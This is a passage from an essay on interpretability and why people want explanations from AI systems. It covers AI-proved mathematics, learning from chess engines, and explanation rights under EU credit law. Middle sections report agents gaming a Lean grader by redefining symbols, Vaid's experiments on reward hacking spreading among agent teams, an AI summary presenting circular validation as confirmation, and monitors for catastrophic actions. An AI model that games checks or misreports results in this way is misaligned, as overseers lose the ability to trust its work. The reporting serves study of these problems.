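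This answers the objection about where to draw the line, but it commits ARC to a harder task. The 432-parameter network is a purely computational case, so ARC couldn't blame a failure on missing facts about the outside world. Christiano says explaining the *AlgZoo* networks would be "a huge milestone". The new plan is at least easier to test, and he thinks that if it's going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

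### When AI systems do the interpreting

Other researchers keep explanations in ordinary language but have AI systems write them. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 read text that activated a neuron in GPT-2, an older model, and describe what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the researchers scored how closely the predictions matched the actual activity. Just over 1,000 of about 300,000 neurons got a description that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

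By 2025, AI agents could run whole investigations. Anthropic had Claude-based agents look for a model's planted goal, an exercise that teams of people had done before. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. ARC's researchers now rely heavily on AI assistance, and in 2026 ARC advertised for someone to automate more of the work.

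But someone has to check the interpreting model. If one model reports that another is honest, the reliability of its report depends on its own honesty and skill, and a third model used to check it would need checking too. Durán and Jongsma made a similar complaint about explanation tools. Adding more models may not help much if developers train them on similar data by similar methods, because the models may miss the same things. Planting known goals and counting how many an agent finds at least provides independent evidence.

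In the discussion under Christiano's post, a reader offered ARC a tool for explaining networks, along with a summary by the AI model Fable. The tool put the 432-parameter network's accuracy at 0.953019, calculated from the weights, which exactly matched the result of random sampling. The code was private, so other readers couldn't test it. The exact match is suspicious, though Fable's summary presents it as confirmation. A sample of a million inputs would typically be off by about 0.0002, so the tool may have counted mistakes in the same sample that was meant to check it.

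### A small checker and a readable statement

Formal proof can stop this regress. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules, such as "if A is true and A implies B, then B is true". The AI that found the proof can be opaque or even dishonest, because the kernel rejects any step that breaks a rule. People only have to trust the kernel, which is short enough for experts to read and for other programmers to rewrite independently. Mathematicians could therefore accept the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, without following all of it.

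A small program could also recompute the score of a heuristic explanation, but the conclusion would be less certain than a proven one, because undiscovered structure could overturn it. If ARC is right that proofs about large networks are out of reach, a kernel can check the mathematics and software an AI produces but can't verify the AI itself.

People still have to read the statement that the AI has proved. In a 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, 100 agents worked on mathematical problems in Lean. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that the same text meant something trivially true. The grading software accepted the proof, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The logic was sound, so someone checking for this can skip the proof,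 but they have to read the definitions as well as the theorem.

ARC's programme also needs someone who knows what its estimates refer to. Christiano says that an explanation of a chess program wouldn't teach anyone the rules of chess, and that the word "trying" would never appear in its output. If the program stopped trying to win, the estimate of its chance of winning would fall. That fall is useful only to someone who knows that the estimate is about winning at chess.

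For a general AI system, the number would have to refer to something like catastrophe, which is much harder to define. One idea at ARC was to have a weaker, trusted model examine each action at length and decide whether it was catastrophic. People could easily read the resulting claim that this detector will flag an action less than once in a billion uses, but the detector's criteria would be hidden in another opaque network. Christiano proposes estimating the chance that something would look horribly wrong to a person who investigated. This definition relies on human judgement, and he acknowledges that it would miss a takeover that no investigation could uncover. Winer thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

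### An organisation made up of agents

The argument that organisations need interpretability assumes that people will still be the ones making sense of events. That might not be true in a company where AI agents did nearly all the work.

A company staffed by AI agents could arguably do without explanations that people can read. Weick thought that people settle for plausible stories partly because they have too much information and too little time to take it in. Agents can read far more of what their colleagues have done, and the company can copy what one agent has learned to the others. Where software can check the results, nobody needs a story. For example, agents looking for shorter delivery routes can pass each other routes and distances, and a shorter valid route is better whether or not anyone understands it. The owners would read the targets and the financial accounts.

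The case depends on the agents staying on the task they were given. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish properly. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label for each submission. The main results below come from OpenAI's model gpt-5.6-luna.

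| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, with an empty record | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

Cheating in teams seems to have started because of one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and were not given the sentence.

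Catching cheats didn't stop other agents from cheating. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. In another experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Cheating also spread without labels in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

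The agents were doing something like sense-making, but badly. They knew the rule, and the record accurately showed that the software had accepted the cheat. But they treated acceptance as permission, and some wrote that past records suggested the approach "was deemed acceptable". An agent's written reasons may not be its real ones, so the experiments that changed only the label are better evidence. Acceptance can't fully explain the copying, though, because many agents also copied rejected cheats. The record may simply have given them working code to copy.

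Such organisations do not necessarily drift. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Language models judged which code was cheating, using a definition that people can read.

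Evidence from outside these experiments is mixed. In the DeepMind case, the system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour that seems to have spread among agents in a real 2026 incident, but notes that the agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

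Honest agents can help if their warnings arrive in time. In one of Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents cheated after a teammate's warning when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record already marked it as accepted. At DeepMind, about 24% of the agents audited the fake proofs, warned others or filed complaints, according to tbreak, but they had no way to stop the spread. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and letting honest agents reverse an acceptance.

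Other agents could do much of this work. But if the hidden tests are wrong too, the agents will enforce the mistake, and only someone who knows what the code was for can correct it. So a weaker form of the premise about people still holds. The owners of such a company don't have to follow each event, but they need to be able to read the rule for accepting work and any agents' reports that the rule has failed.

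When something does go wrong, they will probably want to read more than that. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that misbehaviour by Claude and other systems has created a growing need to trace its causes and explain them to the public. His team has turned towards this work as models have become better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning.

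## Learning from systems that know more than we do

People may want an explanation so they can learn from the system, even when its answer is certainly right and nobody suspects it of bad aims. The clearest cases are in mathematics. Once software has confirmed that a proof is correct, people who read it do so mainly to understand it.

### A proof of 17 million lines

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a simple formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the true count always stays close to this estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which gives similar control over primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

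Alpöge published no paper, only 175,187 files of Lean code with about 17 million lines. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of the written version as 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's bet that most of the material is unnecessary.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They closed by looking forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof". Four days later, Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. They also posted a "readable edition" of 300,000 lines, about four times as long as the compact one, which suggests that a shorter proof isn't always easier to read.

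So far, number theorists have certainty about the result and a rough outline of the proof. The best outline may be a 265-page draft by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, written with the help of three AI systems. As Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates and an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It proves the estimates from published theorems, but only reduces the upper bound to 13 further hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. The central part of the argument is therefore still available only in Lean.

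In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results that appeared that day by how well people had digested them, and put the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis result last. He noted that its proof seems to use the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands program, a vast set of links between number theory and other fields. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

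### Who only needs the answer

Most people who use a theorem never read its proof, and a certified answer may be enough for them. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". Those results now hold unconditionally, and mathematicians can use them without understanding Alpöge's code.

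One such result concerns a way of testing whether a number $n$ is prime. Gary Miller devised it in 1976, and Eric Bach later showed that, if the generalised hypothesis holds, it is enough to repeat a quick calculation for every base up to

$$2(\ln n)^2.$$

For a 20-digit number, that means about 4,000 repetitions. A programmer could run this test long before 2026, but now she knows its answer is always right. Her gain is modest, because slower methods could already guarantee the answer. She wouldn't gain any more by understanding the proof.

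But many users had already assumed the answer. Yates describes the hypothesis as one that everyone believed but nobody could prove. The answer for the Navier–Stokes equations mattered even less outside mathematics. Five days before OpenAI announced its solution, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that engineers already know from experience what fluid simulations can and can't do, so a proof wouldn't radically change weather forecasting. He valued the problem as a source of further advances, and warned that a mostly AI-generated solution might "contaminate" it.

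Users may also want to know whether the new method can prove similar conjectures for many other L-functions, since results that depend on those conjectures are still conditional. To find out, somebody has to know which steps rely on special features of the Dirichlet case, and the certificate doesn't contain that information in any usable form. An AI might work it out, which would weaken the practical case for human understanding.

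### Proofs too long to survey

Mathematicians had a similar argument after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand configurations, far too many to do by hand.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning that they could go through it and see for themselves that it works. Accepting Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem meant relying on a machine, much as a physicist relies on an instrument, so he argued that mathematics now had an experimental element. Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people check proofs, and isn't part of what makes something a proof. On his view,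 Appel and Haken had changed only the method of checking.

Proof assistants have mostly settled the question of reliability in Teller's favour. But William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal, interpreted the controversy as a desire to understand why the theorem is true, rather than much doubt that it was, in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, quotes Thurston's measure of success, which is whether mathematicians' work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math".

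Thurston was partly describing his own career. As a young man he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and other mathematicians then left the subject. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into sharing his way of thinking, and the field grew. His example suggests that a rapid series of correct results can drive people out of a field if nobody passes on the ideas behind them.

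The later work also shows the opposite danger. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, recall that Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn used one of Thurston's theorems about such spaces to argue that great insights with incomplete proofs could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration".

De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp and use. The two used to go together, because nobody could produce an enormous logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. Because of AI, a proof is no longer good evidence that somebody has that understanding.

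In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that an answer without an intelligible proof isn't really a solution. This seems to be mostly a dispute about the word "solution". Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, whether or not anyone can explain the proof. De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing when they describe what is missing. They say that a proof gives a reader grounds for belief that don't rest on anyone's word, since she can in principle check it all herself. This proof is 17 million lines long, so she can rerun the checking software but can't follow the argument.

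A proof that people can read can still be unreliable. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the same hypothesis without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, readers using AI models had told Vakil about problems in the draft. These problems gave number theorists reason to doubt Masullo's argument, even though they could read it. Alpöge's proof was far longer, and they could trust it without being able to read it.

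### Digesting a counterexample

Length isn't the only obstacle to understanding. The Jacobian conjecture concerned polynomial maps, rules that move each point of a space to another using only addition and multiplication. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart, and that another polynomial map can undo it.

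In July 2026 the AI model Fable helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. With $u=1+xy$, it is

$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}u^3z+y^2u(4+3xy)\\ y+3xu^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}.$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the points $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2)$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2)$ all to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. A student can check this on paper. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) independently verifies it in the proof assistant Isabelle.

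Checking the formula doesn't explain why it works, though. For a map of this degree, the determinant could have about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant one, and all of them must be zero, but each of the map's three parts has only 120 adjustable coefficients. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) said that the example in this form looks like "a massive miracle", and set out to explain it with as few miracles as possible.

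Tao's account starts with multiplying polynomials. The cubic with roots 1, 2 and 3 is the product of $(t-1)$ and the quadratic with roots 2 and 3, but also of $(t-2)$ and the quadratic with roots 1 and 3, and of $(t-3)$ and the quadratic with roots 1 and 2. The map that takes a linear and a quadratic polynomial to their product therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic.

However, nearby pairs of factors have different products, as a counterexample requires. Suppose the linear factor has a root near 1 and the quadratic has roots near 2 and 3. If the product changes slightly, all three roots move slightly, and it is still obvious which one belongs to the linear factor. (Tao also fixes a scaling, since doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the product unchanged.)

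These pairs form a curved space with too many dimensions, but the conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space, so Tao takes a slice. Up to symmetry, there are three kinds of slice, depending on whether three associated roots are all different, all the same, or exactly two the same. When exactly two are the same, the slice is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Rewriting the multiplication map in ordinary coordinates gives Fable's formula, apart from trivial changes of variable.

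Tao confirms by calculation that that slice works, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why. He still reduced more than a thousand apparent coincidences to one or two. He also used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and check some of the calculations, so AI helped with understanding the result as well as finding it.

Other readers may want an explanation that requires less geometry than Tao's. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, uses simple properties to explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula. It explains less than Tao does and leaves the coefficients as an open problem.

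The example shows that Tymoczko's concern differs from Thurston's. Anyone can survey Fable's formula in an afternoon, but seeing where it came from took further work.

### When AI writes the explanation

AI systems could presumably write the explanations too. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao says that their exposition often dwells on trivial steps and skims over the novel ones, or even obscures them. He expects them to improve, but worries that a proof can become so polished that its hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. When a human author struggles with a step, the text usually shows it, perhaps in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Readers can see from these signs where to slow down, and they pick up some of the field's tacit knowledge.

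OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, and mathematicians have already started repairing the write-ups. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) found that the papers can be difficult to understand and have incomplete citations, and invited everyone from students to professors to help revise them.

Faithfulness is also a problem. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement doesn't correspond to the written one. When an AI translates a written argument into Lean, it may prove the theorem with a different argument. The theorem is still true, but a student who reads the written proof is studying an argument the computer didn't check, and may learn a step that doesn't work.

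### Chess and Go players as pupils

In chess, researchers can measure whether people have learned something from a stronger system. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, learned entirely by playing against itself, so it may have ideas that people have never taught each other. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues tried to extract some of these ideas in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025).

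They collected positions in which a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves. For each position they compared the network's activations along the line of play it preferred, $z^+$, with those along a worse line, $z^-$. They then looked for a direction $v$ that separates the two:

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z^+\ge v\cdot z^-\ \text{for every pair}.$$

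Minimising the sum of the absolute values in $v$ keeps most of them at zero, so the concept involves only a small part of the network.

Many directions like this would be useless to a person. The researchers kept those they could express better in terms of AlphaZero's own games than human games, which suggested that the concept was new. A grandmaster probably couldn't learn a concept from examples if another network couldn't, so the researchers also trained a weaker version of the network on example positions and checked whether it then found the stronger version's moves in positions it hadn't seen.

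Four of the world's top grandmasters then solved puzzles built from these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves for them, and solved new puzzles. The concepts had no names, and nobody described them in words. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set, though some gained much more than others.

The study taught only four players, so it can't show how large the effect usually is, and some of the gain may have come from getting used to the puzzles. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the players' comments suggested that they had explicitly grasped some of the ideas, but it was hard to judge how completely. The result is still striking because these players had very little left to learn from other people.

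In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to judge the quality of 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. Play improved markedly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these were better than earlier novel moves had been.

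Some of the improvement in Go players' moves could be imitation. A program that scores moves will give higher scores to players who copy its openings, and Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that the gains from Go programs were largest early in the game, when memorising is easiest. But players can't memorise replies to positions that have never occurred, so copying would soon stop helping.

Go programs show their top-ranked moves, how likely each is to win and how play might continue, but not the reasons for them. Professionals seem to have worked out reasons themselves from thousands of examples, which suggests that experts with quick feedback can learn a lot without any explanation from the machine.

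### Do stronger models teach better?

Language models can explain themselves in words, so more capable models might be expected to teach people more. Quan Shi and colleagues tested this with 118 people in *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (NeurIPS, 2025). Each participant discussed with one of several models how to approach a coding or competition maths problem, then had to solve it alone. This separates what the person learned in the conversation from the model's own ability to solve the problem.

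People generally did better after talking to models with higher benchmark scores, but the relationship was inconsistent. Some models helped people much more or much less than the models' own ability would predict. Shi and colleagues conclude that developers would have to train models specifically to transfer knowledge, and can't count on this skill improving along with their other abilities.

The study used models from 2025, and today's may teach better. It also tested people straight after the conversation, so someone could have succeeded by remembering a plan without understanding it. A test a month later on a related problem would be more informative. But the finding fits the Riemann case, where Claude completed a proof that its human partner couldn't yet explain.

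### Physics that no physicist understands

Mario Krenn, the physicist who fears a "dystopia of future science", has encountered a mild version of it in his own work. In the 2010s he and his colleagues wrote a program, Melvin, that designed experiments in quantum optics. One design worked for reasons they didn't recognise. By studying it, they found a general technique for entangling particles of light, and could then use it without the program.

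In 2025, Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published 50 computer-generated designs for gravitational-wave detectors that did better in simulations than the best human designs. Physicists can simulate how such a detector would perform without yet understanding why its design works. Astronomers who only want to detect more black holes might be content with that, but Newsroom America reports that Krenn finds solutions beyond physicists' understanding unacceptable. For him, the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

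Physicists also have a practical reason to want explanations, one that mathematicians lack. No checker can certify a law of nature the way it can certify a proof, so a network's hidden shortcuts can matter in physics as they do in X-ray diagnosis.

Been Kim, Schut's co-author on the chess study, has turned her interpretability research towards teaching people some of what networks have learned. She borrows a concept from educational psychology, the "zone of proximal development", which is the range of things a pupil can do only with help. A lesson should fall within that range, so the best explanation of a network depends on what the pupil already knows. With John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos, she has also argued that people may need new words for machine concepts, because existing words don't fit them.

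It isn't clear that this will work in science. There is no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle for a model of turbulence, and Newsroom America notes that scientists would probably be unhappy with a method they couldn't explain to their peers. A grandmaster can win games with an idea she has no name for, but a physicist has to put her ideas into words to publish them.

### If AI could do the useful parts too

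Most of the practical reasons for understanding could weaken as AI improves. In mathematics, software already finds errors more reliably than readers do. AI may also get better at extending results, though Tao points out that current systems learned from theories that people spent centuries simplifying and connecting. He calls the last stage of this work canonicalisation, in which a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers it the most valuable stage and the one AI is least able to speed up. The 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof is an early sign that AI can help with some of the work of canonicalisation, although a shorter proof isn't necessarily the right one.

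Preserving expertise is a more lasting reason for people to keep working through proofs, because someone still has to read the statement and definitions of whatever an AI proves. Experts in number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but AI systems may later prove theorems about newer and less familiar objects. Reading those statements takes far less skill than understanding every proof, but nobody knows how long mathematicians could keep that skill if they stopped working through proofs altogether.

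Some people would want to understand even if it had no practical benefit. Kim told MIT Technology Review that she wants her young children to become experts in something and to keep the satisfaction of deep understanding. Yates compares mathematics to art, and retells the story of Euclid giving three coins to a student who asked what he would gain from the lessons. Chess and Go players kept playing after machines beat them, which suggests that people can value an activity for itself. De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians shouldn't be satisfied with the comparison to these games, because mathematics was never only about getting answers first.

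This reason doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable. But it doesn't give people who only want the answer a reason to demand explanations, so the people who value understanding will have to find ways to support it. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that has gone to proofs of open problems. Without that credit, a young mathematician who spent three years making the Riemann proof intelligible might be turned down by a hiring committee for having no new theorem.

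## Reasons owed to the people affected

When a bank turns down a woman's loan application, she may think it owes her reasons, even though she has no part in improving the bank's model and may not care how neural networks work. Whether the bank does owe her reasons, and whether anyone has to look inside the model to give them, depends on what she is asking for.

An explanation of a refusal describes what caused it, while a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable. *Justifiability and AI* bases this distinction on one from the philosophy of action, between the reasons that move someone to act and the reasons that count in favour of the act.

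A faithful explanation of why a model refused a loan may not justify the refusal, and a bank could justify a refusal without having such an explanation. Suppose the bank's engineers trace the model's calculation and find that the applicant's first name lowered her score below the limit. That explanation is faithful, and it makes the refusal look worse. Now suppose instead that a loan officer finds in her file that she missed five of her last twelve payments on another loan. Almost anyone would accept that as a ground for refusing her, even if nobody knows whether the model gave the missed payments any weight.

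Some explanation tools may give people a rationale that fits the facts no better than many others would. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* describes a comparison by Boris Babic of the University of Toronto. A court clerk says that a judge denied a prisoner parole because he was wearing an orange shirt. The prisoner was wearing one, but many other statements would fit equally well. Babic thinks that tools such as LIME, which fit a simple model to an opaque one afterwards, produce rationales of this sort.

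### Reasons that everyone could accept

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues that the law should require organisations to show that they can explain and justify automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. He bases this on John Rawls's idea of public reason. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* quotes the philosopher Jonathan Quong's definition of that idea, which requires laws and political institutions to be "justifiable to each of us by reference to some common point of view". People disagree about religion and morality, so a rule that makes sense only to those who share certain beliefs subjects everyone else to their will. A score given without reasons is worse in one respect, because it gives people nothing to accept or dispute.

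According to the double-standard argument, human minds are just as opaque as AI systems. Maclure replies that this compares one brain with one network and leaves out the institutions in which people reason. A loan officer works from written criteria, and a manager or an appeal panel can ask for her reasons. Even if she made up her reason afterwards, the panel can still judge whether it is a good one. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* adds that people know a lot about the social norms behind human decisions, which makes those decisions easier to understand than an AI's. But it questions whether the decision-maker must be the one to state the reason, if others can find it by studying the circumstances.

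Suppose the bank's model predicts almost perfectly who will fail to repay. For some decisions, such accuracy is almost a public reason in itself. Nearly everyone wants doctors to identify strokes correctly, so a doctor can justify relying on a scanner by pointing to its accuracy. Lending is different because people disagree about who should get credit. Even if the model correctly predicts that a man with a progressive illness will default, the bank would still have to defend refusing people because they are ill.

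Maclure's demand therefore still applies when a model is almost perfectly accurate, but it doesn't necessarily require interpretability. He thinks social and institutional answers can also meet it, and are often more trustworthy than technical ones. The bank can publicly defend what its model predicts and which data it uses, and have an officer reconsider disputed refusals. But a model without access to medical records might infer the illness from someone's spending. The bank would have to test for that, either by comparing outcomes for ill and healthy applicants or by examining the model.

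### Acting for oneself

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to evaluate its teachers, and used the results in deciding whom to fire. The teachers couldn't find anyone to explain it. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses this case in *The Right to Explanation* to argue that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy". They need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives to meet those rules, and challenge decision-makers who misapply them. This matters most in institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them.

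Vredenburgh argues that evidence of unfairness isn't enough. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs that involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and a colour would mean nothing to them. They need to know what rule the employer applied and why the employer thinks it is appropriate.

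She asks for a high-level description of the rules, with free help from experts, rather than a full history of each decision, which would cost too much to produce and be too complicated for most people to use. To plan ahead, people also need to know what generally causes the outcome that the rules reward, such as repaying a loan.

Her example of a useful description comes from Australia, where the government's system for detecting welfare overpayments spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. If someone earned $26,000 from six months of seasonal work and then claimed benefits, the system would calculate that she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when she earned nothing. Anyone who hears this rule can see the mistake without looking at the software.

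A very accurate system would leave fewer mistakes to challenge, though perhaps more than people expect. Suppose a lender's model decides a million applications, gets 99.9% right and refuses 100,000. If half of its 1,000 mistakes are wrongful refusals, one refused applicant in 200 has a good case for appeal, but applicants can't work out from the accuracy figure whether they are among them.

The other 199 also need the rule, because they may want to qualify next year. Members of the public seem to agree. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two citizens' juries. The jurors saw little need to explain a stroke diagnosis, but outside healthcare they wanted explanations so that people could improve their prospects.

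Vredenburgh's demand may become harder to meet as models improve. She suggests using a simpler model with explicit rules as a stand-in for a neural network. But the network may outperform simple rules because it departs from them, and the applicants on whom the two models disagree may well be those with unusual circumstances and the most reason to appeal. The lender would then have to use a model it can describe truthfully or learn more about how the network works.

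Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted (summarised in MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, 2025). Their argument seems plausible for a stroke diagnosis, but less so for a credit rule that people have to plan around.

### What European law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked how the firm had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing.

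In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Court held that people subject to a decision based solely on automated processing can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which data the system used, so that they can contest the result.

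An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive the scoring formula and her value for each factor. The Court of Justice ruled that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also can't refuse to explain a decision because its system is complex. If it claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

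The ruling therefore requires a plain-language explanation of a particular result, but doesn't require anyone to trace a network's internal features. The words "actually applied" in effect mean that the explanation must be faithful to how the model produced the result, and CK's contradictory score shows why they were needed. A company with an opaque model needs some evidence that its explanation is true of that model.

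Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers cases where a person makes the final decision using the output of certain high-risk systems. It gives those affected a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. A bank could usually describe the system's role without examining the model's internals, for example by saying that an officer weighed the score against the applicant's savings. But if the score determined the decision, the bank would have to say something about what produced the score.

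Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including credit assessment systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But for these systems, the amending regulation postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a later chapter, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law, shows its wording unchanged. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the EU didn't postpone apply from August.

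A refused applicant may not be able to use Article 86 yet. The postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. For high-risk systems already in use before that date, the amended Act applies to operators only if the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this could keep a bank's present model outside Article 86 for years. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

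Since 20 November 2026, people in France who are refused credit after an automated analysis can ask for an explanation and a human review, according to La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026).

### "You would have been accepted with an income of €36,000"

A company might meet these duties without any interpretability. In 2018, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change in their data would have changed the result. If $x$ is the application, $f$ the model and $d$ a measure of how far apart two applications are, the task is to find the nearest application $x'$ that succeeds:

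$$\min_{x'} d(x,x')\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x')=\text{accept}.$$

Software can find which changes to an application would have altered the decision by submitting altered applications and recording the results. The answer is true of the model even if the model is opaque, and a regulator can confirm it by running the same application again. The Court of Justice said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

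An invented lender shows where the method fails. It scores applicants by

$$s=2I-3D+6Y-12P,$$

where $I$ is yearly income and $D$ is debt, both in thousands of euros, $Y$ is years in the current job, and $P$ is 1 for people who live in a certain district and 0 for everyone else. It lends to anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant who lives in the district earns €30,000, owes €4,000 and has been in her job for two years. She scores 48.

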